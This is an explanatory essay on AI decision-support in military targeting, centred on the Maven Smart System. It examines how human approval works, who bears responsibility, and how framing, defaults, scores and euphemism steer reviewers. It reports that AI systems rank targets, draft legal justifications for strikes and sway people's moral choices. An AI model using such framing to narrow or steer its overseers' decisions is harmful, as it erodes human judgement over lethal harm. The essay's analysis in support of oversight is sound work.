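# How People Approve Lethal and Harmful AI Recommendations, and Who Is Responsible

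## How an AI recommendation reaches the person who approves it

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, which a person may accept or reject. Banks, hospitals, insurers and armed forces all use such systems. Most of the recommendations are harmless, but some can harm people, such as a recommendation to strike a building or to refuse to pay for treatment a patient needs. In these cases the institution usually requires a reviewer, who may be an intelligence analyst, a commander or a doctor on an insurer's staff, to approve the recommendation before it is carried out. Much of the debate about these systems concerns how effective that approval is as a safeguard and how far the reviewer is responsible for the result.

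The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video, because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform built by the data company Palantir. In February 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that the military had relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) recounts her statement alongside reports of Israeli target-recommendation systems in Gaza.

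The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. MSS helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In May, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a congressional subcommittee that the total had passed 13,000 targets and that MSS had over 50,000 users. He also wrote that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the statement he wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours, so "seconds" can describe only part of the process. Officials repeatedly gave the assurance that people always make the final decision on a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, did so on 11 March, when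 he confirmed that his forces were using AI tools, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

### One target, from sensor to damage assessment

Targeting is the work of choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The best public guide to the order of the steps in the US procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the last public edition. The Pentagon has revised it since, most recently in April 2026, without publishing the new text, according to NDTV's reprint of a Bloomberg story, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The best guides to what the software does at each step are public demonstrations and the Palantir documents that CSIS analysed.

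Suppose an enemy keeps missiles in a warehouse at the edge of a town. A commander first sets objectives and priorities, which determine what is worth finding. MSS then gathers sensor data (from 179 sources at Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS) and shows it on one map. Computer-vision models search the images, and one puts a yellow box around the warehouse. Blue boxes on the same screen mark no-strike zones. An analyst decides whether the model labeled the warehouse correctly.

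Outsiders can't easily establish how often the label is right. According to Military Times, Pentagon data from 2024 put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. In May of that year, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the vision models, claimed that they met or exceeded human performance. Both statements are old by the standards of the technology. Whatever the current accuracy, analysts can remove false boxes by checking them, but this check doesn't catch objects that the model missed, because those objects have no box.

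An analyst who accepts the label then decides whether to nominate the warehouse as a target. This takes almost no effort on screen. Stanley, demonstrating the system, moved a detection into the targeting workflow with a "left click, right click, left click", as quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*. Under doctrine, nomination starts a longer process in which staff create an electronic folder for the target and fill it with intelligence on what the place is, what it does for the enemy and what legal limits apply, until it meets the standard for a candidate target. Large language models now help with some of this. CSIS describes tools that find patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action, and Military Times reports that Anthropic's model Claude, inside MSS, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

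Two checks follow, optional vetting and compulsory validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command examine whether the warehouse is what the folder describes. The commander may ask for this where there is a high risk of a mistaken description, or where a site may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies could not handle the workload, and an unfavourable answer does not bind the commander. In validation, a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use force). Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, which they are supposed to update continuously. MSS can display all this, but people have to find out and record whether a building belongs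 on the list.

The software does more at the next stage, the choice of means. An MSS algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Specialists work out which weapon would do the intended damage and how many are needed. Trained and certified staff normally estimate the collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and their property. For the warehouse, that depends on who lives in the nearest houses and when they are at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding a strike by casualty estimates alone or by any purely numerical process.

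Military lawyers advise at several of these points. They mainly check whether the object is a lawful military target (distinction) and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (proportionality). The Field Artillery Association's *King of Battle, Your counsel is calling* places distinction mainly at the selection and surveillance of a target and proportionality at the choice of weapon. When software has already drafted the legal justification, the lawyer starts with a complete argument for the strike and has to look for what it leaves out.

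The commander decides whether to accept, reject or change the ranked list of targets. If the expected collateral damage exceeds the regional command's threshold, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president. MSS sends the request through the chain of command, which staff used to do by hand. In a January 2023 exercise, troops completed the review for such sensitive targets within two hours with targeting tools that they used alongside MSS, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*.

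The order then goes to a unit, whose planners and crew must confirm that the target is still at the location recorded in the folder and that nothing around it has changed. After the strike, the user watches the effects on the same sensor feeds. Analysts judge whether the strike worked, who else it hurt and whether to recommend another, and MSS can store their assessment. This full sequence suits a fixed building that planners have studied for weeks. For a target that appears during the day's operations, such as a missile launcher on a road, the same standards apply, but staff shorten the steps and may know less about the target when they strike.

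People therefore decide something at every stage, but they mostly work from what the previous stage passed on, and the commander at the end sees a briefing that condenses the folder. This was already true in 2018, before MSS was in wide use. The software adds a selection and a ranking before any human judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". CSIS takes the more favourable view that MSS can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. The best-known evidence for its benefits comes from army exercises described in Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. This is a large gain in efficiency, but it does not show how well the 20 people examined each target.

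### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon is a different kind of system, although the two are often discussed together in public debate. The Pentagon defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and includes weapons that a supervisor can override (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Such a weapon can still strike if the person is removed after the system has started, whereas MSS, as its makers and users describe it, cannot lead to a strike unless a person acts.

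The same test explains the vocabulary of the "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human is *in* the loop if the system cannot act until a person approves. A human is *on* the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of* the loop if the system acts and nobody can intervene. These terms describe the person's role, however sophisticated the machine is. A system can require human approval even if it uses a very capable language model, while a crude sensor can set off a weapon without approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* points out that US weapons policy is also based on the operator's role rather than on technical sophistication.

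One system may also combine several of these arrangements. In MSS, the vision models label objects without anyone's approval, but a strike requires an order. "Human in the loop" therefore describes one particular action, and the term is unclear unless that action is named. It also doesn't specify how long the person had to decide, what they could see, or whether they could realistically refuse. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement.

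The boundary matters to lawmakers because software that only recommends falls outside the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that targeting software should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, since it fuses the data and selects the targets. The military may also move the boundary. According to NDTV, the April 2026 doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put a human on the loop. A Pentagon official replied to the story that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

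### What "responsible" can mean

If the strike on the warehouse kills a family next door, the question of who was responsible has at least four meanings. Causal responsibility is having contributed to the outcome, as the analyst, the commander, the pilot, the vision model and the clear weather all did. Moral responsibility is deserving praise or blame for the outcome, which excludes the weather and, on the usual view, the software. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job, such as a commander's duty to see that the checks take place, and it applies even when nothing goes wrong. Legal responsibility is liability under some body of law, and it need not follow blame, since a state may owe compensation for a strike in which no individual committed a crime.

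A person is accountable when others can demand an explanation and impose consequences, which can happen to someone blameless and may never happen to someone who deserves blame. Military Times reports that Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a panel in March 2026 that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. Her remark identifies who will have to answer, but not whether that commander knew enough to deserve the blame. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the military designate one accountable individual for each engagement in which AI generated the target. This rule would also establish who has to answer, but it would not give that individual a better view of the target.

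Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, and both go back to Aristotle, who excused acts done under force or in ignorance. The first is that the person knew what they were doing and what would probably follow, or could reasonably have found out. The second is that their action made a difference and they could have acted otherwise. A decision-support system affects both conditions, because it supplies most of what the reviewer knows about the target and can reduce the reviewer's contribution to a click on an option that software selected and ranked.

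### Wrong recommendations and harmful ones

A reviewer may approve a recommendation that is factually wrong, such as one based on a file that lists a school as part of a military base. Something similar appears to have happened in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war, when a missile hit an elementary school after planners had relied on outdated intelligence, according to preliminary findings. Better information would correct such an error, and it could come from a recent photograph, the school's website, or someone who knows the street. The reviewer's task is to question the recommendation and verify it. The typical human weakness is automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants.

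A reviewer may also approve a recommendation that is accurate but harmful. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which a real target is about to move, and an analyst asks the system for new strike options that use only the forces already in the area. The system offers one, notes that the available munition has a larger blast radius, and updates the estimate of collateral damage. All of this information may be correct, but if many people live within that radius, further checks of the target's identity will not protect them. Someone has to understand what the estimate means and decide whether the target is worth that harm. In the example, the officer, the commander and the military lawyer do this together.

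The same distinction applies outside war. An insurer's software may recommend refusing a treatment because it misread the patient's record. It may also read the record and the policy correctly and recommend a refusal that will leave the patient in pain.

The law of war permits some civilian harm, and a commander who understands an accurate estimate of that harm may reasonably approve or refuse the recommendation. The failure described here is approving a recommendation without grasping the harm, because the presentation left it in a figure, a technical term or a line lower down the screen. Inaccurate estimates are a separate problem. If fifty people live in a building and the estimate is five, the remedy is to count again. A more accurate count would not help a reviewer who approved without registering a correct estimate of fifty.

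## How the layout of options steers the decision

When a screen shows a reviewer a proposed strike, one fact comes first, one option heads the list, and most of the target folder isn't shown. This is framing, the choice of wording, order, options and figures used to present the same facts. Every design frames the decision, well or badly, because even a bare list has an order and leaves something out.

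The best-known demonstration is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. On average, both save 200. People tend to choose the certain programme. But when the experimenter describes the first programme as 400 certain deaths and the second as a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, people tend to choose the second. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that they avoid risks when choosing between gains but take risks to avoid losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, note that many later studies have replicated the effect, although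 its size depends on the task. Expertise does not remove the effect. Physicians choose surgery more often when they read survival rates than when they read mortality rates, according to research that Vicente and Matute (2026) review in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

Framing also affects language models, which now draft some of the material that reviewers read. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models problems like the one above. When given no further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often if the problem mentioned losses. These models answered without extended reasoning. Another 2026 experiment, by Ge and colleagues, found the framing effect in conversational models but not in reasoning models.

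Advice may be harder to protect from framing than a choice between two gambles. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on medical, financial, career and consumer-rights decisions, stating the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4 per cent of the comparisons, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6 per cent. In the most common change, a model answered "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. GPT-5 changed its answer in a third of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in just under a quarter. Stronger models have since replaced both, and none of the scenarios was military. Still, the result shows that framing can affect a decision twice, first through the text a model reads and then through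 the text it writes for the reviewer.

### Which options are on the list

Military software now writes many of the lists of options that commanders choose from. In DASH-2, a US Air Force experiment in 2025, an algorithm generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human operators took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the algorithm's plans would not have worked, and Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people would have to check them "for the foreseeable future" (Breaking Defense, 2025).

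The software did better in the next experiment, DASH 3. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best system's options were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the human planners'. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* adds that this system came from a single vendor, which had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand. The same article describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 to turn incoming intelligence into options for commanders within seconds.

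In these tests, a plan was "viable" if it would work with the fuel, time and forces available. The figures do not measure how the list affected the person choosing from it. A long list can still be narrow. A list of ten ways to attack a warehouse gives a commander plenty of choice about aircraft and weapons but none about whether to attack.

Adding a third option can also greatly change which of two options people prefer, according to research cited in *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in language models. On a strike list, a plan that would flatten a whole street might make a plan that would destroy three houses look moderate. This can happen without the planner intending it, because software that generates every feasible plan will produce some extreme ones.

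The most important option left out may be to do nothing or, more practically, to wait or keep watching. A commander can always refuse a strike. But if refusal appears only as a "reject" button, the reviewer has a time, a weapon and a predicted result for each strike option, and no estimate of what would follow from refusing.

The evidence that including inaction in a list of options affects the decision is indirect. People consistently judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency known as omission bias. Listing inaction lets people act on that preference instead of choosing only among harmful actions. Inaction isn't necessarily the right choice, because a missile launcher left alone may kill more people than the strike would have, and the entry for "wait" would need to include that risk.

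The form of the question matters too. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) points to extensive behavioural research in which people made different choices depending on whether someone asked them to accept an option or to reject it, even though the options were the same. "Do you approve this strike?" and "Do you object to this strike?" may therefore produce different numbers of strikes. (Taking options away also bears on how responsible people feel, which an experiment with drone overseers, described in a later section, tested.)

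### Order and defaults

Ranking is useful when there are too many options to study, but people look at the top option first and often most closely. Researchers try to keep this from affecting their results. Chandramouli and Gernand, for instance, shuffled the position of the safe option on every run so that position could not distort their comparison. A targeting system that always lists the plan it recommends first gives that plan the advantage of position.

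Interface designers deliberately use layout to steer choices, and for ordinary software they have good reasons. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends listing the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it in advance, so that people can achieve their goals "without reading through every option". This saves time for someone choosing a restaurant, but the job of someone reviewing lethal recommendations is to read the options.

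An option selected in advance is a default, which *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) defines as an option that takes effect unless the person actively chooses otherwise. Defaults work partly by saving effort. They also work because some people never notice they had a choice. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* gives the example of workers who stay in whatever pension plan their employer picked.

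Approval systems contain defaults at two levels. The first is the rule for what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop reverses that rule, so the strike goes ahead unless the reviewer stops it. The second is in the approval form, where the software may already have filled in the target type, the weapon or the recommended plan.

### "Thinks" and "marked"

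An experiment with simulated drones shows how hard it is to separate a default from the words around it. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, had 41 people supervise four drones that photographed soldiers. The participants labelled each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral. Everyone worked under four arrangements, in varying order:

| Arrangement | What the drone did | What the person did |
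|---|---|---|
| Manual | Photographed the soldier | Chose a label and confirmed it |
| Advice | Reported that it "thinks" the soldier is, say, an enemy | Chose a label and confirmed it |
| Consent | Reported that it had "marked" the soldier as an enemy, with that label already selected | Confirmed or changed the label |
| Veto | Used the same "marked" message and confirmed the label itself | Could review and change the label |

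People identified 85.0 per cent of targets correctly when told what the drone "thinks", and 89.1 per cent when told it had "marked" the target and was waiting for their consent. They also reported less stress and a lighter workload with the "marked" wording. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that "thinks" may have made people wonder why, while "marked" encouraged them to accept the label without questioning it.

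The experiment can't confirm that idea, because whenever the message switched from "thinks" to "marked", the software also selected the label, which removed a step from the task. One participant liked consent because the ready-made choice "saved a lot of time and attention", and the saved time alone could explain the higher score. Trust ratings also did not differ significantly between the arrangements. To isolate the effect of the word, an experimenter would have to show "thinks" and "marked" both with and without the label already selected.

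The comparison between consent and veto is cleaner because the message was the same and the main difference was whether the label needed approval. Overall accuracy was nearly equal, at 89.1 and 88.5 per cent, but people left the drones' wrong labels uncorrected most often under veto. This fits the view that a default of "go ahead" weakens checking. But each mission had only two wrong labels, and the paper is inconsistent about how often people corrected them. In the results section, corrections fall as the drones gain autonomy, while in the discussion they are highest under consent. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether a label selected in advance makes people miss errors. It does show that such a label can raise average accuracy when the software is right about 92 per cent of the time, as it was here.

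### The stated goal

Software can rank plans only by criteria and weights that someone chose. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for military planning software, has a simulation compare plans on criteria such as probability of success, estimated damage rates and reliability, and then recommend the "optimal" one. The design also calls for a clear explanation of each predicted outcome, so that a commander can judge whether the plan is optimal. But a different goal can change which plan ranks first, even when the facts stay the same.

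Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested what a change of goal does to military decision-makers. For three months, 62 US military cadets, aged 19 on average, worked in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant that gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly gave 41 of them a humanoid robot as the assistant and 21 a human being. Afterwards, each cadet faced an imaginary war with five possible outcomes:

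| Option | Who dies | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

The cadets first chose without advice. About 61 per cent picked one of the three compromises, and the median answer was option 2, which spares most civilians. The assistant then gave each cadet a written recommendation to minimise total deaths, and the cadets chose again. Finally, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, even if more soldiers died, and the cadets chose a third time.

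In this set of options, the advice to "minimise total deaths" pointed to option 5, in which every civilian dies. The wording sounds neutral because it names neither group, and few people would object to it in general. After that advice, 30 of the 62 cadets (48 per cent) changed their judgement, and the median moved from option 2 to option 3. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 (93 per cent) changed again. Some cadets who had ignored the first recommendation also changed their judgement at this point, and every change was towards fewer civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed at first, 16 returned to their original answer and 14 ended with a different one.

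The robot and the human had similar effects. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser shifted, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. Of those who shifted, 18 of the 20 in the robot group and all 10 in the human group shifted again after the second recommendation. Several cadets in the robot group wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but their group shifted about as often as the human group. The human group was so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Tossell and colleagues planned to test whether the two effects were close enough to count as equivalent but did not report the result.

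The cadets' explanations suggest that many had adopted the goal as their own. Few wrote that they were simply following the adviser. One correctly described the new choice as "the lowest number of total deaths among the given options". Another wrote that the new answer minimised total deaths "while also placing the burden on the warfighters". That cadet had either settled on a compromise or misread the table, because the option with the fewest deaths placed the whole burden on civilians. Others refused outright, arguing that soldiers, unlike civilians, had signed up to fight.

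The study's design limits what the percentages mean. Every cadet received the advice in the same order, and the second recommendation was closer to what most had chosen at the start. The second shift may therefore show the power of advice, or cadets may have used the advice as an excuse to return to their own view. No group answered three times without advice, so nobody knows how many cadets would have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Random wavering is unlikely to explain everything, since the answers moved first one way and then the other, in line with the advice. The dilemma also had no "do nothing" option, so a cadet who thought that no war aim justified four million deaths could not record that opinion.

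*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with civilians that did include people who received no advice. In it, 274 Americans judged 20 moral dilemmas, either alone or after discussing each one with a chatbot that argued from moral rules or from overall outcomes. Compared with people who worked alone, those who talked to the outcome-based chatbot gave more weight to outcomes (by 0.67 standard deviations), and those who talked to the rule-based chatbot gave more weight to rules (by 0.77). This makes it more credible that the advice itself moved the cadets, although discussing 20 dilemmas is a stronger influence than reading one recommendation. Lyu and colleagues also found, in a separate experiment with 124 people, that the shifts were still present two weeks later. The cadets' quick reversal may therefore owe more to the opposite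 advice than to the first advice wearing off.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which the chatbot's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people even when it came without an argument.

### Single scores

A score combines several considerations into one number, and the formula has to fix how much of one is worth how much of another. Suppose, with invented figures, that planners have two ways to strike the missile warehouse from the previous section. Plan A uses a large bomb, with a 90 per cent chance of destroying the building and 8 expected civilian deaths. Plan B uses a smaller bomb, with an 80 per cent chance and 1 expected death. The software starts from the percentage chance of success and subtracts *k* points for each expected death:

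- Plan A scores 90 − 8*k*
- Plan B scores 80 − *k*

Plan A wins by 86 to 79.5 if *k* is 0.5, and plan B wins by 78 to 74 if *k* is 2. The ranking reverses when *k* passes 10/7 (about 1.4). A reviewer who sees only "86" and "79.5" can't tell, even by checking the arithmetic, that the order depends on how heavily someone decided to weigh a civilian's death.

In a philosophical paper, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that institutions turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability, and that each conversion involves a value judgement made before anyone sees the options. Ji adds that a score can make an uncertain future look more settled than it is. His examples come mostly from careers and public services, where people are choosing a direction for their own lives, but the point about hidden judgements applies to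 any ranked list. A commander with forty targets can't read forty folders, which is a good reason to have a score, but the display can also show the two or three figures that went into it.

### What the screen leaves out

Uncertainty is easy to drop from a summary, because "enemy vehicle" is shorter than "probably an enemy vehicle". Vicente and Matute studied a similar omission, leaving out how often the software is wrong. They asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue, helped by an AI system that gave wrong advice on 10 of 60 images. Anyone who looked carefully could see the correct answer. Beforehand, one group read that 20 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

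On the ten images with bad advice, students told that "20 per cent are wrong" made errors 13 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those told that "80 per cent are correct" and 29 per cent for those given no figure. The only statistically significant gap was between the "20 per cent are wrong" group and the group given no figure. It appeared in the second half of the assisted task, as the uninformed students came to follow the advice more often. The experiment therefore supports giving people an error rate, but it does not establish that "20 per cent wrong" works better than "80 per cent correct". Afterwards, the uninformed students estimated the system's error rate at 22 per cent, fairly close to the true 17 per cent, so they had followed much of the bad advice despite noticing that the system made mistakes.

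The age of the data raises a similar problem, since an undated old satellite image looks the same as a new one. The preliminary findings about outdated intelligence at Minab do not establish what the planners' screens displayed. Showing the date takes only a few characters and lets reviewers see which recommendations most need a second look.

Information about who is nearby lets the reviewer see the harm that even an accurate recommendation would do. Chandramouli and Gernand tested such information by offering models cards on topics including reliability, the worst case and who would be affected. With access to four cards, the gap between GPT-4.1's responses to gain and loss wording shrank from 62 percentage points to 4. The extra information did not help GPT-4o-mini, whose gap was 60 points without cards and 66 with four.

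The two researchers also gave the problems to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. Decisions made after opening no card or one card showed a 19-point gap between the gain and loss problems, while those made after opening more showed no clear gap. The students chose how much to read, and those who read more may have been more careful, so the result doesn't establish that reading more protects people from framing. The gain problems also always came first and covered different subjects from the loss problems. For the models, most cards counted against the gamble, so the cards may have encouraged the safe choice for reasons unrelated to framing.

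A user's preference for short answers can also cause omissions. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines AI assistants that store facts about their users. When the stored notes suggested that the user liked brevity, the assistants more often named an option without explaining the trade-off. With neutral notes, they did this in at most 3 per cent of answers. A commander who asks for one-line summaries may also get recommendations that omit the trade-off, without realising that the request had this effect.

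### One strike proposal in two layouts

This invented example returns to the warehouse and plans A and B, and adds two facts. The latest image is 11 days old, and analysts estimate a 70 per cent chance that the missiles are still inside. Staff could wait six hours for a new image, with a 20 per cent risk that any missiles leave in the meantime. The two layouts have the same target folder and the same title, "Strike missile warehouse", and differ only in the first screen.

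| | Layout one | Layout two |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown | Plan A, marked "recommended" | Plan A, plan B, and waiting for a new image |
| Already selected | Plan A | Nothing |
| Main figure | Score: 86 out of 100 | Chance of destroying missiles: 63% for A, 56% for B |
| Expected civilian deaths | In the "details" tab | 8 for A, 1 for B, none while waiting |
| Age of the image | In the "details" tab | 11 days |
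| Cost of waiting | In the "details" tab | 20% risk that any missiles leave |
| Buttons | "Approve" and "Reject" | One for each option, and "Reject all" |

Nothing in layout one is false, and the score of 86 follows from the formula above with *k* set at 0.5. But the formula uses the chance of destroying the building, and there is only a 70 per cent chance that the missiles are still inside. Plan A's chance of destroying the missiles is therefore 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the strike would kill about eight people and hit a warehouse with no missiles in it. Plan B's chance of destroying the missiles is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent. Compared with plan B, plan A adds seven percentage points to the chance of success and seven expected deaths, but a reviewer who stays on the first screen of layout one does not see this trade-off.

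The age of the image and the 70 per cent figure would help a reviewer catch a wrong recommendation, and the casualty figures would help them see the harm an accurate one could cause.

Layout two also steers the decision. It puts deaths on the first screen and gives waiting the same space as an attack, so reviewers will probably approve fewer strikes and forgo some that would have destroyed missiles before launch. This layout takes longer to read, too. A reviewer can still choose plan A, and might have good reason to if the missiles are aimed at a city.

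## How euphemism and technical language hide harm

Both layouts of the warehouse strike used the words "expected civilian deaths". Military planners would normally use the euphemism "collateral damage". A euphemism is a mild or technical term used in place of one that names the harm directly. It can be accurate, so a reviewer who checks only whether a recommendation is true may not notice the harm.

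### Moral disengagement

A well-known explanation of how decent people come to do cruel things is Albert Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999). Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, argued that people usually refrain from cruelty because they expect to condemn themselves for it. But this self-censure doesn't start automatically, and people can avoid it without giving up their moral standards. Bandura called this moral disengagement and described eight mechanisms:

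| What the person reinterprets | Mechanism | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy cause |
| The act | Euphemistic labelling | A mild or technical name makes the harm sound acceptable |
| The act | Advantageous comparison | Something worse makes the harm look small |
| Their own part | Displacement of responsibility | An authority ordered or approved the harm |
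| Their own part | Diffusion of responsibility | Many people each did a small piece of the work |
| The consequences | Disregard or distortion | The person avoids, plays down or disbelieves evidence of injury |
| The victims | Dehumanisation | The person sees the victims as less than human |
| The victims | Attribution of blame | The victims brought the harm on themselves |

(A later section covers attempts to measure displaced responsibility in people who take advice from AI.)

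A plain description of plan A from the previous section reads, "Our crew will bomb the warehouse and will probably kill about eight people in the houses next to it." A planner using euphemistic labelling could instead write, "The target will be serviced, with estimated collateral damage of eight." This version leaves out the crew by using what Bandura called the agentless passive. It hides the injury by replacing "bomb" and "kill" with "serviced", a word Bandura compared to the work of a public utility, and it refers to the victims only as an amount of damage.

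Each of these omissions removes something that self-censure depends on. People can compare "bombing houses" with their own standards and feel uneasy, but hardly anyone has a moral rule about "servicing". If the sentence names no agent, the planner has less reason to see the deaths as their own doing, and if it mentions no victims, there is nobody to feel sympathy for. The planner still knows that bombs kill, and would say so if asked, but the sentence doesn't bring it to mind.

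Bandura also noticed that people sometimes describe objects as agents. His example is a driver who told the police that a telephone pole "was approaching". The sentence "the system nominated the building" has the same form but is harder to dismiss, because the software did produce the nomination. The sentence still leaves out the people who chose the system's criteria and the analyst who accepted the result.

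The mechanisms often work together. Bandura described a prison guard who took part in 126 executions by strapping prisoners' legs to the chair. The guard received an extra $35 each time, which he called a lot of money for "baby-sitting". He also pointed out that he had never pulled the trigger.

Bandura was more confident about the effect of euphemism than his evidence justified. He wrote that people behave "much more cruelly" when an assault is given a mild label, and cited one experiment, by Diener and colleagues in 1975. The rest of his evidence consists of examples in which mild language accompanied cruelty. These don't show how much the language contributed, since people may have chosen the words after deciding to do harm. He had better evidence that awareness of injury restrains people. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an authority ordered people to give what they believed were painful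 electric shocks, and fewer obeyed fully when they could see or hear the victim suffer.

### Learning to speak like a nuclear strategist

Carol Cohn, a college teacher, studied what happens to someone who uses such language every day. In the summer of 1984 she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, then spent a year among the civilian experts who developed American nuclear strategy. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes how she attended their lectures, interviewed their students and learned their vocabulary. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities. A "surgically clean strike" meant a nuclear attack on weapons and command centres. According to official estimates at the time, such an attack would kill between 2 million and 50 million people.

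She liked many of the experts and found them humane, so she could not attribute their vocabulary to callousness. She then found that it affected her as well. The words were quick and fun to say, and mastering them gave her a feeling of control. The more she talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her. She could discuss nuclear weapons for days "without once thinking about the people who would be incinerated by them". When she tried asking well-informed questions in ordinary English, the experts treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, and she soon gave up.

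Cohn did not think that plainer words would solve the problem. She quoted an argument about a world in which every missile carries one warhead. Destroying an enemy missile in its silo takes about two warheads, so a side that fires 200 missiles destroys about 100, and "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". That conclusion contains no euphemisms and is correct as a count of missiles. The mistake is to count only missiles when hundreds of nuclear bombs have just exploded in the other country. The Pentagon's figure of more than 13,000 targets in the Iran war has the same limitation, because it does not show how many people were in those targets.

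Cohn's account comes from one observer, has no comparison group, and describes theorists planning a war that never happened. An officer reviewing a strike, by contrast, may watch live video of the place and see the result an hour later, which should make the people there harder to forget. But Cohn saw how the words feel after months of use, which a short experiment can't capture. Other newcomers told her they had stopped noticing the language and had come to believe it wasn't the real problem. She thought it would be a mistake to dismiss their first reactions.

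### Five targeting terms

Most of the words on a strike proposal have a technical job as well as a softening effect:

| Term | Plain meaning | What it omits | What precision it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecute a target | Attack it | The weapon and the people hurt | Covers any means of attack |
| Service a target | Attack it | The violence altogether | Very little |
| Neutralise | Make the target unable to act, perhaps by killing people | Whether anyone dies | The degree or duration of the damage |
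| Collateral damage | Civilians killed or hurt, or their property damaged, in an attack on something else | Who they are, and whether people or objects suffered | The harm was incidental, and those harmed were not lawful targets |
| Target nomination | A proposal to attack a place or person | The attack | Nobody has approved it yet |

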